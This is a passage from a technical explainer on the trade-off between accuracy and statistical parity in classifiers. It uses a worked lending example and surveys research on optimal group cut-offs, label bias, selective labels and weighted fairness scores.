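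The formula divides λ by each group's share, so the smaller group's cut-off moves further. B's cut-off moves one and a half times as far as A's. In the Adult data, men are about two thirds of the records, so the cut-off for women would move about twice as far as the one for men.

Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the trade-off curve applies a cut-off within each group, whatever method produced it. When the measure is the gap in positive rates, the rule always accepts the people above the cut-off. Suppose a lender accepts someone in group B whose probability of repaying is 0.4 and refuses someone else in B whose probability is 0.7. Swapping the two decisions leaves B's positive rate unchanged and raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A rule that could be improved by such a swap therefore cannot be on the curve.

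The converse fails, as Wilms and Heitz point out: a pair of cut-offs can still be a bad choice. The lender could satisfy parity at any common positive rate by taking the most promising people from each group:

| Common positive rate | How the lender gets there | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Refuses all of A's applicants at 0.7 | 0.764 |
| 50% | Accepts B's at 0.4, refuses half of A's at 0.7 | 0.780 |
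| 60% | Accepts B's at 0.4 and 40 of B's at 0.1 | 0.772 |

Lowering group A's positive rate to match group B's reduces accuracy by 4.8 points, and raising group B's to match group A's reduces it by 4.0. The best mixture of the two reduces it by 3.2. A lender that reports a large loss of accuracy from parity may have chosen the wrong common rate.

The guarantee that the best rule favours promising applicants also depends on comparing the groups' positive rates. In one simulation, Wilms and Heitz instead compared the groups' average benefit, counting a favourable decision as +1 for a person with a positive outcome and −1 for anyone else. When the permitted difference was below 0.18, the best rules accepted the *least* promising members of one group.

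### Finding the cut-offs by bisection

The 2022 paper by Zeng and colleagues turns the formula into an algorithm, FairBayes, for anyone who has records instead of known probabilities:

1. Fit any standard model that estimates each person's probability of a positive label, with the protected attribute among its inputs.
2. Apply a cut-off of 1/2 to both groups and calculate the gap. If it is within the limit, stop.
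3. Otherwise, search for the λ at which the gap comes down to the limit, and use the two cut-offs that go with it.

Raising λ raises A's cut-off and lowers B's, so the signed gap can only fall or stay the same. This makes the right λ easy to find by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. Suppose the lender wants a gap of zero. At λ = 0 the signed gap is +0.20. At λ = 0.4, B's cut-off reaches 0, the lender accepts everyone in B, and the signed gap is −0.60, so the answer must lie between these two values of λ.

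| λ | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Positive rates | Signed gap | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 60% and 50% | +0.10 | Higher |
| 0.3 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 40% and 50% | −0.10 | Lower |
| 0.25 | 0.708 | 0.188 | 40% and 50% | −0.10 | Lower |
| 0.225 | 0.688 | 0.219 | 60% and 50% | +0.10 | Higher |

Further steps approach λ = 0.24 but never produce a gap of zero. At that value A's cut-off is exactly 0.7, and 120 people are on it. Moving the cut-off past them changes all 120 decisions at once, and the signed gap jumps from +0.10 to −0.10. To get a gap of zero, the lender has to split them, for instance by a lottery that accepts each with probability one half. The theorem in the 2022 paper allows for this, but the basic algorithm refuses everyone on the cut-off. That would leave the lender with a gap of 10 points in B's favour and an accuracy of 0.756, although 0.804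 is attainable with a gap of that size.

Ties matter less when a model gives nearly everyone a different probability. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, nevertheless adapted the method to handle them. They ran the new version, FairBayes-DDP+, 1,000 times on the Adult data at various limits. These are some of the averages:

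| Limit on the gap | Measured gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.808 |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.805 |
| 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.794 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.791 |

Here too, accuracy falls faster as the gap narrows. Narrowing the gap by about four points lowers accuracy by 0.3 points between the first two rows and by 0.6 points between the third and fourth.

A lender working from records has to estimate the cut-offs, which the invented lender did not. Zeng and colleagues prove that when the limit requires different cut-offs for different groups, the unavoidable loss from finite data depends on whichever is harder to estimate, the probabilities or the cut-offs. Parity therefore increases the need for data in some populations and hardly affects it in others.

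FairBayes adjusts a trained model, so changing the limit means repeating the search but not the training. Altering the training set can produce the same cut-offs. At λ = 0.24, they are 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. If the lender counted every default in group A as 2.33 defaults (0.7/0.3) and every default in group B as a quarter of one (0.2/0.8), an applicant on either cut-off would appear equally likely to repay or default. A model that learned these altered frequencies perfectly could apply the ordinary cut-off of 1/2 to everyone and make the same decisions. Zeng and colleagues develop two versions of this idea in their paper on linear constraints. One resamples the records by group and label, and the other gives mistakes different weights during training.

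### When the rule may not use the group

A *group-blind* rule sees a person's features but not their group, so it cannot apply two cut-offs directly. Menon and Williamson found the best rule for this case. It still compares a person's probability p with a cut-off, but the cut-off now depends on how likely someone with those features is to belong to each group. In the lender's notation, it accepts a person with features x if

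2p − 1 > λ × ( P(A | x)/s_A − P(B | x)/s_B )

The bracket measures how much accepting such people widens the gap. It is positive when their features are more common in A than in B, which raises the cut-off, and negative when they are more common in B.

If the lender's features reveal only the repayment class, this produces strange results. A fifth of each group is in the class at 0.7, so changing those decisions has no effect on the gap. Accepting the class at 0.4, which contains 20% of A and 10% of B, would widen it. Only two changes narrow the gap:

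- Refusing everyone at 0.9 would narrow it by 20 points and cost 25.6 points of accuracy, a price of 1.28.
- Accepting everyone at 0.1 would change the signed gap by 30 points and cost the same 25.6 points, a price of 0.85.

The rule that achieves parity with the smallest loss of accuracy accepts two thirds of the people at 0.1 and still refuses everyone at 0.4. Its accuracy is 0.641, a loss of 17.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the group-aware rule. Allowing a gap of 0.10 between the groups' positive rates raises the best possible accuracy only to 0.727. If the lender will not prefer worse applicants to better ones, it must give everyone the same chance of acceptance, for the reason given in the objection from qualification. The most accurate way to do that is to accept everybody, with an accuracy of 0.524.

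Real features usually reveal more about the group than this. As they reveal more, P(A | x) approaches 0 or 1 for most people, and the group-blind rule approaches the group-aware rule, which has two cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz observed something similar on the Adult data with a learning algorithm by Liu and Vicente, which searches for good combinations of accuracy and parity without access to the protected attribute. At a gap of 0.05, its decisions followed a lower cut-off for one group than for the other, although both cut-offs were blurred. Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal, but the formula gives a reason to expect it wherever there are many proxies for the group. Withholding the attribute then does little to prevent the groups from being treated differently, even if the law distinguishes between the two kinds of rule.

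Menon and Williamson's formula also suggests a simple way to build a group-blind rule. They train one ordinary model to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combine the two predictions using λ, which can be changed without retraining. On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, the trade-off was generally competitive with that of a more elaborate method that builds the constraint into training.

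### A bound from the base rates

Everything so far assumes that someone knows or can estimate the individual probabilities. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that needs only the base rates:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates − gap

The proof has two steps.

1. Within a group, the positive rate can differ from the base rate by at most the error rate. If a classifier accepts 50% of a group in which 41% have positive labels, at least 9% of the group must be people whom it accepts despite a negative label.
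2. Getting from A's base rate to B's takes three moves: from A's base rate to A's positive rate, from there to B's positive rate, and from there to B's base rate. The first and last are no longer than the two error rates, and the middle one is the gap. Together they must cover the difference in base rates.

In the lender's case, the groups' base rates differ by 0.19, so under parity their error rates must add up to at least 0.19, and at least one group must have an error rate of 9.5% or more. This holds for every possible classifier, however good its data. But the lender's best rule under parity has error rates of 24% in A and 19% in B, which add up to 0.43, and even its original rule's error rates added up to 0.37. Most of these errors occur because repayment is hard to predict. The bound doesn't account for that difficulty, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy an ordinary lender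 would lose under parity.

The bound is exact for a perfect predictor, whose positive rates equal the base rates. Since every outcome is certain, |2p − 1| equals 1 for everybody, and closing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by the share of the population in the group whose decisions change, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Accuracy therefore falls least if parity is reached by accepting 76 defaulters in B, which lowers it by 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.076, from 1 to 0.924. The error rates are then 0 in A and 0.19 in B, and their sum equals the bound.

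Parity lowers the perfect predictor's accuracy by 7.6 points and the ordinary lender's by 3.2, even though the perfect predictor's original gap was slightly smaller. The ordinary lender can reverse its decisions on applicants at 0.4 and 0.7 with little loss of accuracy because it was unsure about them. Better information removes these doubtful cases, but the perfect predictor is still far more accurate under parity, at 0.924 against 0.780.

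In any population, accuracy under parity is at most 1 minus the product of the smaller group's share and the difference in base rates. On the Adult data, this ceiling is 1 − 0.325 × 0.199, or about 93.5%. The best classifiers on these data reach only about 86% without any constraint, so the ceiling doesn't rule out any accuracy achieved so far. The ceiling also becomes weaker as the smaller group shrinks, because a high error rate in that group then has little effect on overall accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's bound adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by size, so it still reflects those errors.

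Zhao and Gordon also trained neural networks on the Adult data against an adversary like Edwards and Storkey's, with sex as the protected attribute. A weight sets how strongly training penalises a network whose internal numbers reveal a person's sex.

| Training weight | Overall error rate | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 |
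| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The errors rise as the gap falls, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but the sums are far above the bound, which is about 0.17 at a gap of 0.03. The table is more useful as evidence of how much accuracy is lost by reducing the gap. Raising the training weight to 5 removed five sixths of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it further to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. That second loss is weak evidence of how much accuracy parity requires giving up, since the network with a weight of 5 already had nearly the same gap with a much smaller loss.

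At a gap of about 0.03, the network was right for 83.4% of people and FairBayes-DDP+ for 79.7%. Optimal cut-offs give the best accuracy possible with a given set of probabilities, but they cannot make up for probabilities that are less informative.

### Estimating the best attainable curve

A firm needs the whole trade-off curve to tell whether its classifier gives up more accuracy than necessary. Wilms and Heitz show that the curve depends only on the groups' sizes and how the probabilities are distributed within each group. The invented lender's table of repayment classes contains exactly this information, and every point above was calculated from it without data on anyone's income or debts. Wilms and Heitz argue that estimating two such distributions should be easier than predicting individual outcomes well, although a firm still needs good individual predictions to reach the curve.

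Wilms and Heitz tried a more conventional estimate of the probabilities on the Adult data, using a logistic regression that was trained on 5,000 people and didn't include the protected attribute. They applied 10,000 pairs of cut-offs, one for each group, to 40,222 other people and kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both accuracy and the gap. Their curve lay clearly above the one from Liu and Vicente's algorithm. Knowing each person's group can't explain the whole difference, because the curve was also higher at the point of maximum accuracy, where both groups have the same cut-off. The algorithm lost accuracy there because it blurred the cut-off.

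Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the curve using only each person's probability and group. Without a constraint, the best rule predicts the more likely outcome for each person, so its error rate for a person with probability p is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of these values is the lowest attainable error rate. For the lender this average is 0.188, which matches its accuracy of 0.812.

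Under a limit on the gap, the cut-offs are no longer 1/2, and they depend on group shares that must also be estimated from the data. Sharma and colleagues therefore split the list in two. They use one part to estimate the group shares and calculate the cut-offs for a given λ, and the other to estimate the error rate and the gap that those cut-offs produce. They trace the curve by repeating this for different values of λ, chosen by bisection.

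They prove that the estimates at a fixed λ approach the true values as the list grows, and they calculate a sufficient list length. For the cut-offs, this length grows with the square of λ, so the parts of the curve nearest to parity, where λ is largest, are the hardest to estimate. The length also grows with the inverse fourth power of the group's share, so halving the share can multiply the length by 16.

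Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with the results of four existing methods on three kinds of data: simulated data with known probabilities, images with probabilities from many people's labels, and the Adult data with probabilities from a logistic regression. Averaged over five runs, the curve's estimated error was lower than the error of three of the methods at every gap, as it should be if the curve is a true limit. The fourth method, MIFPO, often gave errors below the curve for statistical parity. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to MIFPO optimising a different lower bound, which rules may be unable to reach.

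Several conditions limit what a firm can conclude from such a curve. The proofs assume that probabilities vary continuously, so they do not cover the invented lender with its four classes. They also assume that λ is fixed in advance, but bisection sets it using the data. Sharma and colleagues suggest a predetermined grid of values as one way to fix this. Their method covers only group-aware rules, so a group-blind classifier may fall short of the curve even if it is well designed.

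The most serious condition is that the probabilities are right. Suppose the lender's model were overconfident and gave 0.95 and 0.05 for applicants whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The estimated curve would then start at an accuracy of 0.844 instead of 0.812, and no rule could achieve it. Nobody knows the true probabilities for the Adult data, so a curve that lies beyond every existing method may mean either that better rules are possible or that the model is overconfident.

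## When the labels themselves are biased

Accuracy measures agreement with the recorded labels, so if the labels are wrong about one group, the classifier with the highest measured accuracy tends to reproduce those errors. Part of the measured loss of accuracy from imposing parity then comes from no longer reproducing them. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a US health-care algorithm that used patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Errors of this kind, which depend on a person's group, are called *label bias*.

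### A lender with biased records

Suppose the lender's records are right about everyone except the 40 people in group B with a recorded repayment probability of 0.4. Their true probability is 0.9, but staff have been recording late repayments by such borrowers as defaults. We can expect 36 of the 40 to repay, but the records would show only 16 repayments.

| Rule | Gap | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
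|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off at 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.812 | 0.792 |
| Also accept the 40 in B | 0.10 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| Also refuse 60 of A's applicants at 0.7 (parity) | 0 | 0.780 | 0.800 |

Parity lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on the recorded labels but raises it by 0.8 points on the true ones. The difference comes from 20 people whose labels were misrecorded and who are accepted only under parity. Correcting one of these labels gives parity one more correct decision and the rule without parity one fewer, so it shifts the comparison by two decisions. Parity loses 32 correct decisions on the recorded labels, so 16 such people would be enough to cancel the loss.

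The rule in the middle row does better than the other two. Group A's records are correct, so refusing 60 of its good applicants only lowers accuracy. Full parity overcorrects because the true base rates still differ, at 60% and 46%.

The location of the errors also matters. If the 20 misrecorded people were among B's 200 applicants with a recorded probability of 0.1, the true probability in that class would be 0.2, and both the original rule and the parity rule would rightly refuse the whole class. Accuracy on the true labels would be 0.792 for the original rule and 0.760 for the parity rule, so parity would again lose 3.2 points, even though group B's true base rate would be the same 46%.

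### Experiments with known errors

Researchers rarely have true labels to compare with the recorded ones, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, created the errors themselves. They generated some datasets from scratch. They also took the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, and corrupted those labels at varying rates. In the main experiments, the true label was independent of the protected attribute, an assumption known as "we're all equal". The COMPAS data do not satisfy it, so Wick and colleagues removed test records until the groups' base rates matched.

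They trained an ordinary classifier and three fairness-aware ones on the corrupted labels, then scored each against both the corrupted and the true labels. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. The fairness-aware classifiers were sometimes less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels, as in most earlier work. But they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

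The result may look circular, since parity holds in the true labels by construction. Wick and colleagues reply that parity alone does not guarantee accuracy, because a random classifier satisfies it too. But in their tests on COMPAS data with unequal true base rates, enforcing parity reduced accuracy on the true labels when label bias was low and improved it only when the bias was higher. Likewise, the lender's break-even point is 16 misrecorded people because the errors must outweigh the real difference between the groups.

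A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, objected to its reliance on synthetic data. The meta-review recommended acceptance for the ideas, despite weak experimental validation. The experiments show that greater fairness can reduce accuracy on biased labels while increasing it on true ones, but not how often this happens outside a simulation.

### Which constraint corrects which bias

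In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask when a fairness constraint leads a learner with biased data to the same rule it would have chosen with correct data. In their model, the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability η, so the groups have equal true base rates. Group A's data are correct. Group B's data omit some people with positive labels, record some as negative, or do both. These errors affect B's positives at random, regardless of their features.

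Suppose η is 0.2 and a share ν of B's positives are recorded as negative. Among the people in B whom the best rule accepts, the recorded share of positives is then 0.8 × (1 − ν). If ν exceeds 0.375, this share falls below one half, so an unconstrained learner rejects everyone in B.

A parity constraint prevents this, because the learner would then have to refuse everyone in A as well. If r is group B's share of the population, refusing everybody looks worse than the best rule as long as

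(1 − η)(1 − rν) > 1/2

The left side is the recorded share of positives among everyone the best rule accepts across both groups. With η = 0.2 and the lender's r = 0.4, the condition holds until 94% of B's positives are mislabelled. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives an equivalent condition for parity when mislabelling is the only bias. In Blum and Stangl's model, parity works under the same condition as equal opportunity, although they had called parity inadequate for this kind of bias.

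Enforcing parity can cause errors when people are missing from the data rather than mislabeled. Suppose half of each group is qualified, the features identify the qualified people perfectly, and half of B's qualified members are missing from the data. For every 100 people in B, the data then include 25 qualified and 50 unqualified people. The correct rule accepts a third of B's records and half of A's, so a learner that enforces parity on these records cannot use it. If the learner still accepts half of A, it must accept some unqualified people in B.

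| Constraint, applied to the biased data | Some of B's positives recorded as negative | Some of B's positives missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Can recover the best rule | Fails in the example above |
| Equal opportunity | Can recover the best rule | Can recover the best rule |
| Equalised odds | Fails | Can recover the best rule |

Favier and colleagues prove a more general version of the result for missing people. If the selection of records is biased against one group's positives but not the other's, the correct model will usually show a gap on the selected records, even if the whole population satisfies parity. Their example of possible selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration's fraud model relied on data that came largely from tips, and the public may have been more willing to report people of other nationalities.

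Wick and colleagues observed the resulting overcorrection. They made positive cases scarcer in the protected group's training data, and two methods that enforced parity on those data then favoured that group. A third method, which measured parity on unlabelled records without the selection bias, kept the two groups' positive rates nearly equal. The NeurIPS reviewer questioned how anyone would obtain such records in practice.

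Exact recovery also depends on Blum and Stangl's assumption that everyone's probability of a positive label is either η or 1 − η, so a cut-off can move a long way between the two values without changing a decision. The invented lender has applicants with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and parity changes decisions about them. Sharma and Deshpande prove a similar result for equal opportunity in general populations, but only for people whose probabilities are far enough from one half.

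### Sound labels and noisier features

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume instead that the labels are correct and the bias is in the features, which separate qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. In their example, half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each of these averages.

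The best cut-offs are halfway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with error rates of 2.3% and 6.7%. They violate equal opportunity because the disadvantaged group's cut-off misses a larger share of its qualified people. Lowering that cut-off to 2 makes the shares equal but raises the disadvantaged group's error rate to 9.1%.

The trade-off in this example concerns equal opportunity, the main subject of the work. Statistical parity requires no loss of accuracy here, since the two best cut-offs each accept half of their group. Lowering the second one would create a gap of almost seven points. Dutta and colleagues note that the argument also applies to statistical parity when the best rules violate it.

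Dutta and colleagues then prove that there is always an "ideal" distribution of features for the disadvantaged group under which the fair rule is also the most accurate. They conclude that accuracy on biased data is a problematic measure and that researchers should consider accuracy on ideal data. But the existence of such a distribution is weak evidence about any actual population, because any rule would be perfectly accurate in a world made to fit it. The lender's parity rule, for example, would be perfectly accurate if everyone it accepted repaid and everyone it refused defaulted. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distribution is not unique without further assumptions.

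Their practical proposal, to add features, is more useful. A new feature helps if it carries information about the label that the existing ones lack. In the example, suppose we add a second test with the same spread, on which unqualified people in the disadvantaged group average 1 and qualified people average 2. Using both tests reduces that group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error rate under equal opportunity from 9.1% to 7.3%. This reduces the trade-off without any claim about what an ideal world would look like.

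### Tests with two sets of labels

A few datasets have both a biased and a more reliable label for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024) trains fairness methods on the biased labels of one such dataset, about school performance, and tests them on both kinds of label. Over five random splits, accuracy fell as fairness increased on the biased test labels but rose with fairness on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so evaluating on biased labels can lead to choosing the wrong method. This is better evidence than results from corrupted COMPAS labels, but it comes from a single dataset.

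In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), the user writes down an explicit model of how the labels became biased. One test on photographs of faces used the original annotators' labels for training and a cleaned set for evaluation. The method improved predictions on the cleaned labels and moved the gap towards its level in the cleaned data. That level was not zero, so matching it is different from achieving parity.

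Other experiments corrupt the training labels and keep the test labels clean. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) did this with Adult, German credit and other datasets, mislabelling some people and leaving others out. Many standard fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased, though a few simple ones, including reweighting the records, remained stable. Ordinary logistic regression trained on correct data often beat most of the fairness methods trained on biased data, so improving the data may help more than improving the fairness constraint.

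The damage from bad labels also varies between datasets. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that changed the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. When all of them were changed, the balanced accuracy of logistic regression (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) fell from 0.77 to 0.73 on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and from 0.67 to 0.55 on COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute. Women make up only 15% of the high earners in Adult, which limits how much errors about them can affect balanced accuracy for the whole population.

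When the bias is in the features, the accuracy lost by enforcing parity depends on which feature is biased. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, enforcing parity reduced accuracy only slightly when historical bias affected one of two features, but considerably when it affected the other.

### When refused applicants have no labels

A lender's records are also incomplete, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is known as the *selective labels* problem. The invented lender accepts 520 people, of whom 428 are expected to repay, but it never learns whether the 480 it rejects would have repaid. Without assumptions about those 480, we can say only that its accuracy is between 0.428 (if all of them would have repaid) and 0.908 (if none would).

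The missing labels do not affect the gap, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves parity out of its analysis. But they do affect how much parity changes accuracy. Refusing 60 of A's applicants at 0.7 loses 24 correct decisions, which the lender can estimate from its past loans. The lender has never lent to people like B's 40 applicants at 0.4, so accepting them could lose 40 correct decisions or gain 40. Parity could therefore lower accuracy by as much as 6.4 points or raise it by as much as 1.6.

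One response is to train a model on the accepted applicants and use it to fill in the missing labels. This works only if refused applicants resemble accepted ones with the same features. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show how to estimate the trade-off under that assumption if every kind of applicant also has some chance of acceptance. A lender with a fixed cut-off does not meet the second condition.

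Liu and colleagues also derive what can be concluded without the assumption. They test whether a rule already in use could be efficient under any possible set of missing labels. A rule is efficient if no other rule can improve its accuracy in either group, or reduce its gap, without making another of these three worse. If the existing rule fails the test, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap, whatever the missing labels are. A regulator could then object to the existing rule without knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid. They have not yet published an application to real data.

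### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to lend to some of them. Suppose the lender makes trial loans to 20 of the 40 applicants in B whose recorded probability of repayment is 0.4. If that probability is right, about 8 will repay, and the chance of 13 or more repaying is 2%. If the true probability is 0.9, about 18 will repay, and the chance of fewer than 13 repaying is below 0.1%. Even this small trial would almost certainly distinguish the two cases. If the recorded probability is right, the trial results in four fewer correct decisions on average than refusing all 20, and the people who default may be worse off for having borrowed.

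Trial loans supply missing labels but do not correct wrong ones. If the same staff keep recording late repayments as defaults, the probability estimated from the trial will again be near 0.4. The lender also needs an independent measure of the outcome, such as payment dates and amounts, for at least a random sample of borrowers from each group.

Evidence from outside the records can help too. Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups although the groups commit them at similar rates. Labels based on those arrests are suspect, and it is reasonable to assume equal true base rates. Without comparable evidence about loan repayment, a lender can't assume that its two groups repay at the same rate.

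Some explanations can be ruled out from the records alone. Suppose someone claims that the lender's groups have equal true base rates and that the same proportion of repayments in every class of group B was misrecorded as defaults. In B's best class, 90% are recorded as repaying, so at most a tenth of repayments can have been misrecorded. The true base rate in B is then at most 41%/0.9, or 46%, well below A's 60%. Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this check, which also allows for defaults recorded as repayments and for errors in both groups. Their formula puts the true base rate between 56% and 67% in A and between 34% and 46% in B. These ranges do not overlap, so the claim fails for this lender. The check assumes that errors do not depend on a person's features, so it cannot rule out errors concentrated in one class, like those in the example with 40 misrecorded applicants.

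Such errors are harder to detect without clean labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, compare labels with a model's confident predictions to find likely mistakes in human-annotated images. Their correction works if the user correctly identifies the group with the cleaner labels. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that a biased but well-meaning person has overwritten the true labels, and correct for this by reweighting the records. Without clean labels, both methods rely partly on an assumption about how the errors arose.

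If payment records and trial loans confirm the lender's original probabilities, the loss of 3.2 points is real. Wick and colleagues accept this and say that earlier work on the trade-off is sound where its assumptions hold. Finding label bias also does not necessarily justify parity. If corrected records showed that the most accurate rule would accept 70% of B and 60% of A, lowering B's rate to match A's would turn away good borrowers in B, the group disadvantaged by the original records.

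## Combining accuracy and discrimination in one score

Even with sound labels, the lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. One way to decide is to combine the two quantities in a single number and choose the rule for which it is highest:

score at t = accuracy − t × gap

The weight t is zero or more. Zemel and colleagues fixed t at 1, called the score "Delta", and used it to choose their algorithm's settings. Edwards and Storkey kept the name but let t vary.

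The weight t is the most accuracy, in percentage points, that the lender would give up to narrow the gap between the groups' positive rates by one percentage point. At t = 0.3, this is 0.3 points, or three correct decisions among 1,000 applicants. The score can also use two weights that add up to 1, as in w × accuracy − (1 − w) × gap. Dividing by w doesn't change the ranking and gives t = (1 − w)/w, so "equal weights" means t = 1.

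The lender's original rule has a cut-off of 0.5. The middle rule also accepts group B's 40 applicants at 0.4. The parity rule makes the same change and also refuses 60 of group A's 120 applicants at 0.7.

| Rule | Accuracy | Gap | Score at t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.812 | 0.20 | 0.812 | 0.792 | 0.752 | 0.612 |
| Middle | 0.804 | 0.10 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.774 | 0.704 |
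| Parity | 0.780 | 0 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |

The original rule wins at t = 0, the middle rule at 0.1, and the parity rule at 0.3 and 1. Two rules have the same score at the weight

switching point = difference in accuracy ÷ difference in gap

The original and middle rules score equally at t = 0.008/0.10 = 0.08, and the middle and parity rules at t = 0.024/0.10 = 0.24. The original rule therefore scores highest below 0.08, the middle rule between 0.08 and 0.24, and the parity rule above 0.24. These thresholds equal the lender's two lowest ratios of accuracy lost to discrimination removed, since a change raises the score once t exceeds its ratio.

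### Why the choice changes in steps

Each rule's score, plotted against t, is a straight line that starts at the rule's accuracy and falls more steeply the larger its gap. The best attainable score at each t is given by the highest of these lines. For the lender, it is 0.812 − 0.20t up to t = 0.08, then 0.804 − 0.10t up to t = 0.24, and 0.780 from there on.

The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, which here means that it falls less and less steeply. Because each rule's score follows a straight line, the rule with the best score at a weight halfway between two others has a score there equal to the average of its scores at those two weights. The best scores at the two outer weights are at least as high as that rule's scores there, so the best score at the halfway weight is no more than their average.

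The steepness of the edge equals the gap of the best-scoring rule, so raising the weight can never increase that gap. It can't increase accuracy either, because a rule with higher accuracy and no larger gap would also have scored best at the lower weight. When there are only a few rules to choose from, one rule scores best over an interval of weights, and then another does. As the weight t passes 0.08, the lender's gap drops abruptly from 0.20 to 0.10, although the best score changes without a jump.

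Edwards and Storkey attribute the steps in their results to switches between models and say the results are often not very sensitive to t. That is true within a step, but near a switching point a tiny change in t can halve the gap. If repayment probabilities varied continuously and the lender could use any cut-offs, the steps would merge into a gradual decline.

The selected rule changes in steps as the weight changes, so evenly spaced weights are a poor way to explore the options. Of the eleven weights from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, one selects the original rule, two select the middle rule and eight select the parity rule. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2020) warn that evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of similar solutions, so they space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They apply their weights during training, so each new value requires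 training another network.

The switching points between finished models can be calculated exactly, so no grid is necessary. The calculation starts with the most accurate model and finds its switching point with every model that has a smaller gap. The model with the lowest switching point is the next to have the best score, and the calculation repeats from there. The original rule's switching point is 0.08 with the middle rule and 0.032/0.20 = 0.16 with the parity rule, so the middle rule comes next.

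### Above what weight parity always wins

At t = 1, the lender would give up ten correct decisions to close one point of the gap. But it never has to give up more than four, because it can close a point by changing its decisions about four people in group B.

The same reasoning gives a general bound, derived here and not taken from a published source. Suppose there are two groups, the lender knows everyone's repayment probability, and it may use any rule, including one that takes group membership into account. Let s be the smaller group's share of the population. Then exact parity is optimal whenever t exceeds s.

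1. Take any rule with a gap g above zero. Change the decisions for a fraction g of the smaller group, by accepting more of its members if its positive rate is the lower one and refusing more if it is the higher one. The two rates are now equal. (The lender may have to draw lots within a class to get the exact number.)
2. The people affected make up s × g of the population. Each changed decision loses at most one correct answer, so accuracy falls by at most s × g.
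3. Closing the gap raises the score by t × g.
4. The score therefore rises by at least (t − s) × g, which is positive if t exceeds s.

Every rule with a gap therefore scores lower than some parity rule. The smaller of two groups is at most half of the population, so at t = 1 a parity rule scores highest in every two-group population, whatever the base rates. Somebody who chooses t = 1 because equal weights seem neutral is in effect choosing the most accurate rule that satisfies parity.

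In the lending example the bound is t = 0.4, but parity already gives the best score from t = 0.24 because the decisions the lender reverses were doubtful ones. The bound is exact for the lender with perfect foresight, who has no doubtful cases. That lender's score of 1 − 0.19t falls to 0.924, the accuracy of its best parity rule, at t = 0.4. On the Adult data, where women are 32.5% of the records, the bound is 0.325.

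With more than two groups, the bound is 1/2 if the gap is the highest positive rate minus the lowest. Moving every group to the median rate, weighted by group size, removes the gap. At most half of the population is in groups above the median and at most half in groups below it, so the move lowers accuracy by at most half the gap.

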